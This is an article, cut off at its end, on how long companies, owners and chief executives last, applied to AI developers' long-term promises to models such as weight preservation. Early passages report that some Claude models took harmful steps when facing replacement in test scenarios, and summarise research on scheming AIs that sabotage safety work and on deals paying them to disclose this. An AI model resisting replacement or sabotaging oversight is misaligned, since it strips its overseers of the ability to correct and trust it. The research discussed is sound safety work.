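# How long companies, owners and chief executives last, and what this means for promises to AI models

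## What a lasting promise needs, and how survival is measured

Corporate longevity is how long companies, their owners and their chief executives stay in place. Researchers usually study it by taking a cohort, a group of companies that started in the same period, and counting how many remain after each year. These counts matter to anyone who holds a promise that falls due far in the future, such as a pensioner or the buyer of a thirty-year warranty, because whoever made the promise must still be there to keep it. Since 2025, AI developers have begun to make such promises to their own models.

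### Promises to AI models

On 4 November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, committed to keeping the weights of every model it releases to the public. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever keeps them can run the model again. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) also covers models in significant internal use from then on, and sets the minimum term at "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". One reason for the commitment was that, in fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had taken harmful steps when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic hoped that a gentler retirement would give models less to resist. Its other reasons were users' attachment to particular models, research on older models and, most speculatively, the models' welfare. Anthropic also promised to interview each model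 on retirement and record its preferences, though it did not promise to act on them.

Nearly all of the promise's term falls after a model has left service. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a customer documentation page, lists six models the company retired between February and August 2026. Judging by the dates in their names, they had lasted between twelve and about twenty-five months. Keeping such a model's weights for ten years therefore means keeping them for eight or nine years after most customers have moved on.

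The terms of the promise have already changed once. In January 2026, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have, restated the promise with an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights. It also extended the promise beyond the company's life, but only as a commitment to try to find a way to preserve the weights if Anthropic ceases to exist. The document warns that it is likely to change in important ways. The original wording was still on Anthropic's website in late August 2026, and the customer documentation still referred to long-term preservation at the end of November.

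Anthropic has done more than store the weights for one model, Claude Opus 3. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. It also gave the model a newsletter for at least three months, in response to the model's request for somewhere to share its reflections. Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for other models.

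OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has made a looser promise. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a 1 May 2025 post, quoted in TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4*, that the company would keep GPT-4's weights on a special hard drive to give to historians. The post covers only that model and doesn't say how long the weights will be kept. OpenAI makes a firmer promise about retiring models in *Deprecations*. It will give at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. Customers can check within a year whether OpenAI kept this promise.

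Anthropic would not break its promise to preserve the weights by dissolving, because the guarantee lasts only as long as the company does. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, passed on the complaint that this ties the models' fortunes to the company's, and suggested that Anthropic could commit to having someone else store the weights until they are safe to release. The constitution's promise to try to preserve them beyond the company's lifetime goes some way towards that, but it doesn't specify who would store them.

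Some researchers want developers to promise much more than storage. *Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 Redwood Research essay by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, discusses misaligned AIs, which have goals their developers did not intend. It focuses on an AI that acts strategically and sabotages safety work when it can, but has less than about a 1% chance of gaining lasting power. The AI also expects a more capable model to replace it soon, and has no assurance that the replacement will share its goals. With poor alternatives, such an AI might agree to reveal its misalignment, report security holes or do honest safety research in return for compensation.

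The payment would be a donation to a foundation, earmarked for the AI's interests. The authors expect most of the money to stay in escrow until the world has reached "civilizational stability" and people can judge in retrospect whether the AI kept its side of the deal. The delay is needed because humans in 2028, when the essay's scenario is set, might be unable to tell whether a model had held back its best ideas. Better tools for reading an AI's motives could later settle the question, if somebody had kept the records. An AI that cares only about the near future would have little use for such a deal.

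Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, by Lukas Finnveden, extends the idea to compensation. A company would promise that if an AI helps the company at a cost to the AI's own interests, the AI will not end up regretting it, especially if it acted on false information. Finnveden expects that a future society with very capable and trustworthy AIs could reconstruct what happened, and asks companies to save the weights, and ideally the prompts, until then. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns the proposal into sample text for a fictional developer. That developer would save the weights of every deployed system, unless the models asked otherwise, so that it could compensate them later. However, it only states an intention to provide compensation and says it cannot yet make firm commitments. The draft also leaves out any procedure for changing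 the policy, but strongly recommends that a real policy include one.

None of these long promises or proposals has a fixed date. The storage promise lasts as long as Anthropic does, which could be five years or a hundred. The escrowed payment depends on the world reaching a certain condition, so any estimate of its timing depends on how one expects AI development to go. If the transition to very powerful AI is fast and ends well, the money might be due within a decade. If the transition is slow or politically messy, payment could plausibly take thirty years. For a promise made in 2026, it therefore makes sense to ask whether anyone will still be there to keep it in 2036 and in 2056.

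### What can fail

A company's legal entity, owners, chief executive and intentions can each change while the others stay the same. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October 2026 to begin its first public sale of shares, shows how separate these can be. The entity is a Delaware public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. After the sale, a company formed by the seven co-founders would hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, would generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The chief executive is Dario Amodei, one of the co-founders.

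Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the arrangement as keeping the founders in charge indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust. In his reading, the trust takes over once enough founders leave. Control of Anthropic could therefore change hands without a sale or a change of name, and a dataset that records only mergers and bankruptcies would not show this change.

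A company's intentions can change even when its chief executive does not. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause AI development in February 2026, and that the organisers of a critical statement held this against it. Anthropic had the same chief executive before and after. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic reverse a change it made in version 3.0 of its safety policy. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI changed its published principles in April 2026. These cases are weak evidence that Anthropic would delete stored weights, because a safety policy is not a promise to a model and companies expect to amend such documents. But the promise to keep weights is similar in form, since it is also a public statement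 that the company can rewrite.

A company can survive and intend to keep its promise but still be unable to pay. Storing weights is cheap, and Anthropic called its commitment to do so a small and low-cost first step. Paying an AI for its cooperation might be expensive. Redwood Research gives the extreme case of an AI that gives up an 80% chance of taking over the world. No company could hand over 80% of all future resources in return, so any honest offer would need a cap.

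How a company changes hands affects which of its obligations carry over. In a merger under Delaware law, the surviving company takes on the debts and duties of the companies that merged into it. If someone buys a company's shares, the company keeps its obligations under the new owner. A buyer of assets, however, takes on only the liabilities it agrees to, outside a few exceptions such as fraud or a sale that amounts to a disguised merger. Such a buyer could acquire the weights of every Claude model without any duty to keep them. In an American bankruptcy, a company can, with the court's approval, reject contracts that both sides have yet to finish performing. The other side then has a claim for damages, which it often recovers only in part. The court can also approve a sale of assets free of most claims against them. These rules cover legal obligations, and a pledge to a model is probably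 not one. A contract is a bargain between parties that can sue each other, but Anthropic asked its models for nothing in return, and a model is not a legal person. The model therefore has no claim that a merger could carry over or a bankruptcy court could value. A customer or researcher who had relied on the pledge might try to enforce it, but it is doubtful that they would succeed.

Advocates of deals with AIs know this. Forethought notes that no law protects AI systems from fraud. To get around the problem, Redwood Research proposes a foundation whose trustees would represent the AIs' interests and make contracts on their behalf. It concedes that binding trustees to this purpose might be pretty hard, because the legal system has no ready way to do it, so it would rely partly on choosing trustees who care about the mission. For money the foundation already holds, the AI depends on the survival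 of the foundation rather than the developer, and on the trustees who succeed the first ones.

A committed promisor, then, is one that still exists, can still perform and still means to. Historical records seldom show what a company meant to do, so they allow only stand-ins, and three of them are practical:

- A promisor passes the successor test if the company, or another that took over its legal obligations, still exists.
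- It passes the independence test if it has also gone through no change of control, meaning that the power to direct it has not passed to a new owner.
- It passes the leader test if, on top of that, the same chief executive still runs it.

The leader test is the strictest and comes closest to measuring willingness to keep a promise, but it errs in both directions. A new chief executive may honour a predecessor's promises out of conviction or concern for the company's reputation, and the dropped pause commitments show that a chief executive who stays may not honour their own. Redwood Research argues that public commitments are harder to abandon because going back on them is embarrassing. That seems right over a few years, but it is less clear how embarrassed a successor in 2056 would be to abandon a commitment posted on a web page in 2025.

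There is a little direct evidence on whether promises to models are kept. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, tested whether Claude would accept a deal to reveal its misalignment, and Finnveden says the experiment's main commitments were kept. Those commitments fell due almost at once, so the only substantial evidence on longer-term promises is the general record of companies and their leaders.

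### Hazard, survival and half-life

The basic measure is the hazard rate: the chance per year that a company or leader still in place at the start of the year will leave. Suppose it is 5% and never changes. Of 100 companies, about 95 remain after one year. In the second year the 5% applies to those 95, so slightly fewer leave, and the losses go on shrinking as the group does. If exits happen evenly through each year rather than all at the end, the share still in place after t years, called the survival rate, is

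S(t) = e^(−0.05t)

where e is the constant 2.718. After ten years the exponent is −0.5 and 61% survive. After thirty years it is −1.5 and 22% survive. The half-life, the time it takes for half the cohort to disappear, is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the hazard, or 0.693/0.05, which comes to about 14 years. (Multiplying by 0.95 once a year gives 60% and 21%, a difference too small to matter here.) The average life in such a cohort is 1/0.05, or 20 years, well above the half-life, because a few very old companies pull the average up. "Average lifespan" and "half-life" are therefore not interchangeable, though popular accounts often treat them as if they were.

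The formula can also convert a survival rate into a hazard. If a study reports that half of a cohort survived ten years, a hazard of 0.693/10, or 6.9% a year, would produce that result. This conversion lets us compare studies that followed companies for different lengths of time.

These survival rates affect how much a developer has to promise. If an AI believes a promise of payment only to the extent that the payer is likely to still be around, a 61% chance of survival over ten years makes a promised $100 worth $61 to it. The developer would have to promise about $165 to match a guaranteed $100, or about $450 if the wait were thirty years. Redwood Research notes that humans can offset doubts about their credibility by offering more, but adds that an implausibly high offer may itself look like a trick. Promising more is therefore a poor remedy for a very long wait, and putting the money beyond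 the developer's reach at the outset looks better.

Assuming a constant hazard simplifies the calculation but can cause large errors over long spans. If a cohort faces a hazard of 10% a year for its first five years and 2% a year afterwards, 55% survive after ten years, the same as under a constant 6%. An analyst who had seen only those ten years and assumed a constant rate would forecast 17% survival at thirty years, when the true figure is 37%. Most studies of companies follow any one cohort for less than thirty years, so a forecast for 2056 depends heavily on how the hazard changes with age.

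### Where lifespan figures go wrong

Studies end while some of their subjects are still going, which statisticians call censoring. If a company is still alive when the data stop, we know only its minimum lifespan. Suppose ten companies are founded in 2016 and followed until 2026. Four end, after two, four, six and eight years, and six are still going. The four completed lives average five years, which is far too low an estimate for a group in which most members have already lasted ten. Treating the six survivors as if they had ended in 2026 raises the average to eight years, which is still too low.

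The better method is to count exposure. The ten companies spent a combined 80 years at risk (20 for the four that left and 60 for the six that stayed), so the hazard is 4/80, or 5% a year. That implies an average life of 20 years, four times the naive answer.

Censoring is harder to handle when companies enter a study at different times. Suppose researchers start with 100 companies and 10 leave in the first year. Another 40 are so young that their data end there. Of the 50 still followed, 5 leave in the second year. The standard approach, the Kaplan–Meier method, multiplies each year's survival rate among the companies under observation that year, which gives 90% times 90%, or 81%. Counting 15 departures out of 100 would wrongly give 85%, because nobody observed the 40 young companies in their second year. The method works as long as companies whose data end early are just as likely to leave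 as the rest.

That condition often fails when companies can exit in several ways. A company that a rival buys in its sixth year can no longer go bankrupt independently in its ninth. Bankruptcy and acquisition are competing risks, because whichever happens first prevents the other from being observed. If the hazard of acquisition is 3% a year and that of failure is 2%, then after thirty years 22% of the companies are still independent, 47% have been acquired and 31% have failed. A researcher who treated the acquired companies as censored would report that 45% fail within thirty years. That figure applies to a world without takeovers, in which the acquired companies would have kept facing the same risk of failure.

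The kind of exit matters more for promises than the total exit rate. An acquisition ends a company's independence but usually leaves a legal successor, while a liquidation usually doesn't. The table applies the three tests to the same invented rates, plus a 10% yearly chance that the chief executive leaves an independent company. It assumes that buyers fail as often as the companies they buy and inherit those companies' obligations.

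| Test | Exits that count | Hazard per year | Pass after 10 years | Pass after 30 years | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor | Failure | 2% | 82% | 55% | 35 years |
| Independence | Failure, acquisition | 5% | 61% | 22% | 14 years |
| Leader | Failure, acquisition, new chief executive | 15% | 22% | 1% | 5 years |

The rates are made up, but they show how much an estimate depends on what counts as survival. Two people could agree on every fact about the same companies and still disagree about the chance that a promisor lasts thirty years. One could put it at 55% by asking whether any legal successor is left, and the other at 1% by asking whether the same person is in charge. Claims about how long companies last are hard to compare for the same reason. Many datasets record an exit whenever a company leaves a stock exchange, so they count a profitable company that a larger one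 bought the same as one that went bankrupt.

Survivorship bias enters earlier, when a researcher chooses whom to study. Suppose 1,000 companies started in 1976 and faced a hazard of 5% a year. By 2026 about 82 would remain. A researcher who traced the histories of successful companies from this group in 2026 would see only these survivors, all fifty years old, and might conclude that well-run companies last half a century. But someone who received a promise from one of the 1,000 in 1976 would have had only an 8% chance that the company would still exist in 2026.

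A study can avoid survivorship bias by fixing its list of companies at the start and following all of them, including those that later became obscure. The same applies to choosing a reference class, the group of past cases used to estimate a new one. The fair comparison for Anthropic or OpenAI is with all the companies that looked as promising at the same stage, including the ones that disappeared, which most people would struggle to name. Comparing them only with the technology companies that dominate the market in 2026 would be misleading, because those companies are the winners of earlier contests.

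## New businesses and newly listed companies in the United States

American employers report their staff and wages every quarter for unemployment insurance. These reports cover nearly 97% of non-farm employment, and the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics links them over time. The agency can therefore follow almost every business that opened in a given year, which avoids survivorship bias.

### Two cohorts of new businesses

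The unit in these records is the establishment, a single place of work such as a shop, office or factory. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that of the 569,419 establishments that opened in the year to March 1994, 102,360 (18%) were still open in March 2017 (*18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open*, 2018). It also reports that 34.7% of those that opened in the year to March 2013 were still operating ten years later. The table gives the hazard at selected ages.

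| Age reached | 1994 cohort: still open | 1994 cohort: hazard in that year | 2013 cohort: still open | 2013 cohort: hazard in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 79.6% | 20.4% | 79.6% | 20.4% |
| 2 years | 68.1% | 14.4% | 68.9% | 13.4% |
| 3 years | 60.6% | 11.0% | 61.4% | 10.9% |
| 5 years | 49.6% | 8.6% | 50.6% | 8.5% |
| 10 years | 33.6% | 5.9% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| 15 years | 25.5% | 6.3% | – | – |
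| 20 years | 20.3% | 4.1% | – | – |
| 23 years | 18.0% | 4.1% | – | – |

The two cohorts started nineteen years apart and went through different recessions, yet they lost the same share of businesses in their first year and were about a percentage point apart after ten. Recessions affect survival rates, but less than one might expect. In the year to March 2009, for example, the share of the older cohort's remaining businesses that closed rose from 5.2% to 6.3%. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *1-year survival rates for new business establishments by year and location* (2024), which covers nine regions and every birth year from 1994 to 2022, first-year survival stays between 71.4% and 84.6%.

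Newer figures extend both series. Rim (2025), in *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years*, put 30-year survival at around 13%, using data to March 2024. Only the 1994 cohort was old enough to provide that figure, so its remaining businesses must have kept closing at a rate of between 4% and 5% a year after 2017. Axios (2025) reported that 51.6% of the businesses opened in the year to March 2019 had reached their fifth year. Rim calls five-year survival for businesses launched in 2018–19 the highest on record and suggests that pandemic loans, stimulus payments and cheap borrowing helped. But Axios reported in 2026 that an above-average share of the businesses started in 2022 had closed within three years.

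If establishments in the 1994 cohort had kept closing at the average rate of their first ten years, under 4% would have reached thirty. More than three times that share did, because the closure rate fell as they aged. This also means that a business's odds improve once it has lasted a while. A new establishment in that cohort had a 34% chance of being open ten years later, compared with 51% for one that had reached its fifth birthday and 60% for one that had reached its tenth.

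Everyday experience makes businesses seem more likely to last than they are, because old businesses employ so many people. *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments* (Grimoldby, 2026) reports that in March 2025, establishments born before March 1993 made up 14% of the national total but employed 38% of private-sector workers. Those less than a year old made up 11% of establishments and employed 3% of workers.

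### Why the hazard falls with age

Sociologists call the high early death rate the liability of newness, a term Arthur Stinchcombe introduced in 1965. He argued that a new organisation has to invent its routines, teach people unfamiliar roles and win the trust of strangers, all at once. On this view, the death rate falls with age because businesses learn. The rival view is that it falls because businesses that were weak from the start close first, which leaves a stronger group even if no individual business improves.

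Survival counts alone can't show whether establishments become safer with age or whether weaker ones close first. Suppose half of all new establishments are weak and have a 30% chance of closing each year, while the other half are strong and have a 4% chance, and neither kind ever improves. In the first year, 17% of all establishments close. After ten years, only about one in twenty-five of the remaining establishments is weak, and the overall yearly closure rate has fallen to 5%. This hypothetical mixture leaves 49% open after five years, 35% after ten and 15% after thirty, close to the 50%, 34% and 13% in the real 1994 cohort.

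An old business is safer than a new one under either explanation, so the difference hardly matters to someone who knows only a promisor's age. The explanation matters more when there are other reasons to think the promisor strong. If the weeding out of weak companies explains the whole pattern, age adds little to those reasons, but if companies learn, even a strong one becomes safer with time.

Loderer and Waelchli (2013), in *The End of the Corporate Life Cycle*, tried to separate the effect of learning from that of hidden differences between companies. They followed 10,219 companies listed on American stock exchanges between 1978 and 2009, leaving out utilities, financial companies and each company's first five years after listing. The hazards of bankruptcy and takeover both declined with age, measured from incorporation, although they had expected older companies to run out of growth and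 become more vulnerable to both. A 25-year-old company could have an exit hazard as much as 35% below that of a 5-year-old. The decline remained after they allowed for hidden differences, which supports learning as an explanation, at least for failure. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the method has to assume how those differences are distributed, and other researchers found a roughly constant hazard among listed North American companies from 1950 to 2009.

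The decline in takeovers with age seems to come from older companies that have few growth opportunities and established technologies, and are already reasonably well run, so a buyer has little to gain from them. Once Loderer and Waelchli accounted for this group, the effect of age on takeovers disappeared. When a whole industry was in distress, however, older companies were more likely to fail than younger ones, perhaps because they had specialised in what they did best.

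### Establishments are not firms

A promise comes from a firm, which may have one establishment or thousands. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a chain store's new branch, which counts as a new establishment although the firm has only expanded. If a firm closes its first office and carries on elsewhere, the closure still counts as a death. The records also follow an establishment through a change of owner, so a working factory that a bankrupt company sells can count as a survivor even if the buyer took on none of the seller's obligations.

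The yearly count also misses some of the businesses that close soonest. It is taken each March, so a business that opens in May and closes in December never enters a cohort. Knaup followed establishments that opened in 1998 from the quarter in which they opened and found that 13% had stopped operating within six months.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *New business establishments* (2005) gives the closest equivalent figures for new firms alone. It covers only new firms that opened a single establishment in 1998, and finds that 66% survived two years and 44% survived four. In the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications, 38% survived four years. Among all new establishments, including branches of existing firms, the four-year figure was 54% for the 1994 cohort and 55% for the 2013 cohort. Higher survival in this group makes sense, since a new branch usually has a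 parent company's money behind it. But the 1998 firms also went through the 2001 recession, and they were tracked from the quarter they opened, which captures early closures that the March counts used for all establishments miss. The difference between firms and branches therefore probably explains only part of the ten-point gap.

The Census Bureau has a separate series, Business Dynamics Statistics, that does follow firms. According to the bureau's *About this Program*, a firm includes every establishment under its operational control. Its *BDS FAQ* states that a firm dies only when it and all its establishments cease operations, so a company that disappears in a merger is not counted as an exit. A survival rate based on that definition comes close to the successor test. It is useless for the independence test, because a company could change hands repeatedly without being counted as an exit.

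*New U.S. Business Establishments* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that by 2023 the labour agency counted about 1.6 million more establishments than the Census Bureau did. Part of the reason is that a growing number of employers serving elderly and disabled people appear only in the labour agency's count. The labour agency also records more establishments for many firms. The average new establishment had 2.7 employees in 2021, down from 6.4 in 1996.

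### Companies new to the stock market

Companies that sell shares to the public are a more plausible comparison for a large AI developer. The best-known study of their survival, Fama and French's *New lists* (2004), covers companies that joined the major American stock markets from 1973 to 2001. On average, 156 joined each year from 1973 to 1979, and 549 a year from 1980 onwards. As the numbers grew, more of the new companies had very poor profits, more had very rapid growth, and survival rates dropped sharply. Fama and French suggest that raising money from shareholders had become cheaper, which allowed weaker companies to list, along with companies whose profits lay further in the future.

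Newly listed companies became much less profitable between the 1970s and the 1990s. Fama and French (2001) calculated that they earned 17.8% of book equity (the accounting value of the shareholders' stake) in 1973–77, compared with 13.7% for all listed companies. In 1993–98 they earned 2.1%, compared with 11.3% for all listed companies.

Buyouts as well as bankruptcies can lower the share of companies that stay listed on an exchange. *IPO Failure Risk* (Demers and Joos, 2005) examined only failures, using 3,990 American initial public offerings (IPOs), or companies' first sales of shares to the public, from 1985 to 2000. Within five years, about 20% of the non-technology companies had failed, as had 16% of the technology companies outside the Internet business. Including Internet companies raised the technology figure to 21%, which implies that roughly half of the Internet companies failed.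 These rates are probably somewhat low because the data stopped in 2003, before the companies listed in 1999 and 2000 had completed five years.

A 20% loss spread evenly over five years is a hazard of about 4.5% a year. Loderer and Waelchli's companies, all at least five years past their listing, had a failure hazard of 2.2% a year (1,831 failures in 83,790 company-years). The periods and the companies differ, but the gap suggests that newly listed companies also face a liability of newness, even if they have been in business for years.

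Takeovers accounted for 55% of exits among those established companies and failures for 28%. The remaining 17% included companies that went private or moved to another exchange. The takeover rate works out at 4.2% a year. If these average rates held steady, about 80% of companies would avoid failure for ten years and 52% for thirty. Some 46% to 53% would still be independent after ten years and 10% to 15% after thirty, depending on whether the other exits count as a loss of independence. Loderer and Waelchli themselves estimate that about 30% of companies that reach the age of 20 will still be independent at 40.

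The number of new listings fell sharply after 2000. Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2025) counts an average of 402 IPOs a year from 1990 to 1998 and 114 a year from 2001 to 2024, using a narrower definition than Fama and French. *Where Have All the IPOs Gone*, by Gao, Ritter and Zhu, attributes part of the decline to small companies selling themselves to larger ones instead of listing, because they can earn more as part of a larger company. Some companies that would once have listed and later left the exchange therefore never list, and those that do list are larger. In Ritter's figures, 55% of companies listing since 2001 had annual sales of at least $100 million in 2024 dollars, up from 43% in 1990–98. Survival rates from the 1990s may well be too pessimistic for these more recent listings.

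### The comparison with a large AI developer

Small-business survival rates are a poor guide to how long a company with thousands of employees will last, but the way they change with age is useful. Anthropic, founded in 2021, has already survived the years in which an ordinary establishment is most likely to close. A five-year-old establishment had a 51% chance of lasting another ten years, which is better treated as a rough minimum for such a large company's chance of survival than as an estimate.

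Size should help after listing as well. Ritter's figures for IPOs from 1975 to 2020 show that 28.5% of companies with sales of at least $100 million lost more than half their market value within five years, compared with 52% of smaller companies. A collapse in share price often comes before a failure or a cheap takeover, though it isn't a failure in itself. Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?* describes the 2026 listings of start-ups already valued at $100 billion or more. The cohorts above include almost no companies like them, so it is hard to know how much further the advantage of size extends.

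Fama and French's warning about distant profits applies more directly to AI developers. A developer that lists based on what its models are expected to earn years from now resembles the new listings that lowered survival rates, even if it is many times larger. If it lists at the end of 2026, its riskiest period would probably run to about 2031. That is half the wait for a promise due in 2036, but only a sixth of the wait for one due in 2056.

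Voting control protects a company from takeover less than it seems to, because founders with a veto could still agree to sell. The founders' special share at Anthropic could block a buyer they didn't want, but Loderer and Waelchli cite earlier research showing that the overwhelming majority of takeovers were friendly, even in the 1980s. A high price is probably better protection, since very few buyers could afford a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, though a developer in serious trouble would be much cheaper.

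## Listed North American companies, 1950 to 2009

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) follows 26,561 companies whose shares traded in North America at some time between 1950 and 2009, using Compustat, Standard & Poor's database of company accounts. It counts a company's age from the year the company first reports sales in Compustat, so one that listed forty years after its founding starts at age zero. It counts a company as dead in the year it stops reporting sales there.

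Death in this sense is close to failing the independence test, because a company stops publishing its own accounts once another absorbs it. The two differ when a new majority owner takes control of a company that keeps reporting, or when a company leaves the stock market without changing hands.

### Four estimates of the half-life

The study estimates the half-life in four ways. The survival rates in the table follow from its fitted curves.

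| Method | Half-life | Remaining after 10 years | Remaining after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only companies that both entered and left | 7.0 years | 37% | 5% |
| Maximum likelihood | 11.9 years | 56% | 18% |
| Kaplan–Meier | 10.5 years | 52% | 18% |
| Nelson–Aalen | 10.8 years | 53% | 19% |

The seven-year figure is too low because it leaves out the nearly 6,900 companies that were still reporting sales in 2009. Daepp and colleagues show the effect with companies born in 1975. Half of them had disappeared after almost 12 years, but the halfway point comes more than two years sooner if the companies that outlasted the data are left out.

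Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the hazard that makes the observed record most probable. If the hazard is constant, this estimate is the number of exits divided by the total years of exposure. The result is 0.058 a year, which gives the 56% and 18% in the table. The Kaplan–Meier and Nelson–Aalen methods let the hazard vary with age. Kaplan–Meier multiplies yearly survival rates, while Nelson–Aalen adds up yearly hazards, and with this many companies the two give nearly the same answer.

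Three of the four methods agree closely, but they all rely on Compustat, whose early records are unreliable. It shows almost no exits in its first two decades, and every company already present in 1950 lasted at least 19 years. Companies surely failed and merged in the 1950s, so the early records probably cover mostly companies that survived.

Daepp and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on data from 1975 onwards. Leaving out years with hardly any exits should raise the hazard, yet their maximum-likelihood estimate fell to 0.051. According to the published totals, about 25,900 companies reported sales after 1975 and fewer than 6,900 remained at the end, so roughly 19,000 left. The estimate seems to have fallen because it counts only the 14,268 companies whose whole lives fell inside the period and treats the other exits as unobserved. Counting every exit over the same number of company-years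 would give about 0.068. At that rate, 51% of companies remain after ten years and 13% after thirty, somewhat fewer than in the study's main result.

### How companies leave

Mergers and acquisitions account for 45.1% of the deaths in the study, bankruptcy for only 4.5% and liquidation for 3.5%. Another 2.8% went private, and leveraged buyouts (purchases made largely with borrowed money), reverse acquisitions and changes of reporting format together make up about 1%. The remaining deaths are labelled "other" (28.0%) or "unlisted" (15.2%), which explains very little.

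The share of promises that still have a legal successor depends heavily on what happened to the companies recorded as "other" or "unlisted". If only bankruptcies and liquidations leave no successor, and buyers fail as often as the companies they buy, the failure hazard is about 0.5% out of a total hazard of 5.8%, and 87% of promises still have a legal successor after thirty years. If every "other" and "unlisted" company also failed, the failure hazard is about 3%, and only 41% of promises have a successor at that point. After ten years, the figures are 95% and 74%.

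A second database, from the Center for Research in Security Prices (CRSP), narrows the range a little. It records why each company left the main American exchanges. *The U.S. listing gap* (Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, 2015) used these records to count 17,303 departures between 1975 and 2012. Mergers accounted for 56%. In 41%, the exchange removed the company for cause, for example because its share price or market value had fallen too low. The company left voluntarily in 2.5%.

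Mauboussin and Callahan (2023), in *Birth, Death, and Wealth Creation*, estimate that bankruptcies make up about three-quarters of removals for cause. Bankruptcy would then account for nearly 30% of all departures, about six times its share in the Compustat data. If this estimate is even roughly right, many of the "other" companies had in fact failed, and the more pessimistic end of the range is more accurate. But some companies keep operating on a small scale for years after an exchange removes them, so counting every removal as a failure would overstate the number of failures. Loderer and Waelchli's failure rate of 2.2% a year, which leaves 52% with a successor after thirty years, still looks like a reasonable middle estimate.

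Most acquired companies were still working businesses when they were bought. Doidge and colleagues built a model that uses a company's share price, recent returns, profits and size to predict whether it would leave the exchange through a merger or be removed for cause. Of 4,786 companies acquired in mergers between 1997 and 2012, the model classed only 177 as ones that an exchange would otherwise have removed. Buyers usually also took on people who could explain what the business had promised.

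About two-thirds of the buyers were listed companies. Eckbo and Lithell (2025), in *Merger-Driven Listing Dynamics*, therefore argue that many of the companies missing from American exchanges still exist inside their acquirers. When they adjust for mergers, the fall in the number of listed companies since 1996 disappears. A company's survival inside its acquirer helps a bondholder more than an AI model with an unenforceable pledge, because the buyer's managers didn't make the pledge and may see no reason to pay for it. Acquisition is the most common way for such pledges to pass to people who had no part in making them.

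### Does age matter?

Daepp and colleagues conclude that a listed company's chance of disappearing in the next year barely depends on how long it has been listed. The same holds within each business sector, and separately for mergers and for other causes of disappearance. Co-author Marcus Hamilton told the Santa Fe Institute, the research centre where the team worked, that it made no difference whether a company sold bananas or airplanes.

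This does not necessarily contradict the liability of newness among ordinary businesses, because the study counts a company's age from when it enters Compustat. By then, the company has usually survived its first years and has often just raised money from investors. Slightly fewer companies died in their first few years in the database than a constant hazard would predict. Daepp and colleagues connect this with a "liability of adolescence", in which a new company is safe until its starting capital runs down.

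The constant hazard also fits badly at high ages. To match the Kaplan–Meier results, the authors had to let their curve level off before every company had gone. For the data from 1975 onwards, the fitted share of companies gone after t years is

0.765 × (1 − e^(−0.090t))

This never exceeds 76.5%, however large t becomes, so under this curve 23.5% of companies form a permanent group that never leaves. The overall hazard therefore falls as the other companies leave, from 6.9% a year at the start to 5.1% after ten years and 1.6% after thirty. The curve for the full period has a permanent group of 7.5%, and its hazard falls more gradually, from 6.8% to 4.2% a year over thirty years.

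No company is really immortal, and 35 years of data could not reveal one. The permanent group is partly a way to make the curve fit. The post-1975 estimate also appears to leave out some exits, which would tend to make the group look larger than it is, because the missing exits belong to the companies that had been listed longest. Still, the authors take the need for such a group as a sign that more companies have very long lives than a constant hazard would predict. They also found that companies lasted longer if they were larger when they entered the database, so the hazard should fall somewhat with age simply because small companies drop out sooner.

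In the CRSP records, age seems to affect how companies leave more than how often. Doidge and colleagues compared companies listed within the past five years with more seasoned ones. Between 1977 and 1996, 7.4% of the young companies and 7.9% of the seasoned ones left in an average year, a difference that was not statistically significant. But 58% of the young companies that left did so for cause, compared with 36% of the seasoned ones. Each year, exchanges removed about 4.3% of young companies and 2.8% of seasoned ones, while buyers acquired about 3.0% and 4.9%, so the two differences nearly cancelled out. After 1996, the gap in removals for cause shrank to less than half a percentage point, as mergers became much more common among young companies.

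The main risk for a recently listed company is therefore failing the successor test, while loss of independence becomes the main risk later. This may be consistent with Loderer and Waelchli's finding that takeovers became rarer as companies aged, because their sample began five years after listing. Takeovers may become more common in the first years on the market and rarer after that.

Small differences in the hazard rate produce large differences in estimated survival over a century. Daepp and colleagues extrapolate their result to a century using a rate of about 0.1 a year, which gives a survival chance of 4.5 in 100,000. On that basis, if the world had 100 million companies that behaved like those in their data, about 4,500 would last a century and none would last two. But 0.1 is close to the rate from the method that leaves out survivors. At their better estimate of 0.058, about 3 companies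 in 1,000 would last a century, nearly seventy times as many. Under the curve that levels off at 7.5%, 75 in 1,000 would. All three figures come from the same sixty years of data, which aren't enough to determine which is right. A forecast for 2056 is also uncertain, though less so. The survival chances from the two methods that gave 0.058 and 0.1 differ by 13 percentage points at thirty years.

Daepp and colleagues mention Kongo Gumi, a Japanese firm that lasted far longer than any such estimate. It was founded in 578 and went into liquidation in 2006, and another corporation bought its assets.

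### Merger waves and company size

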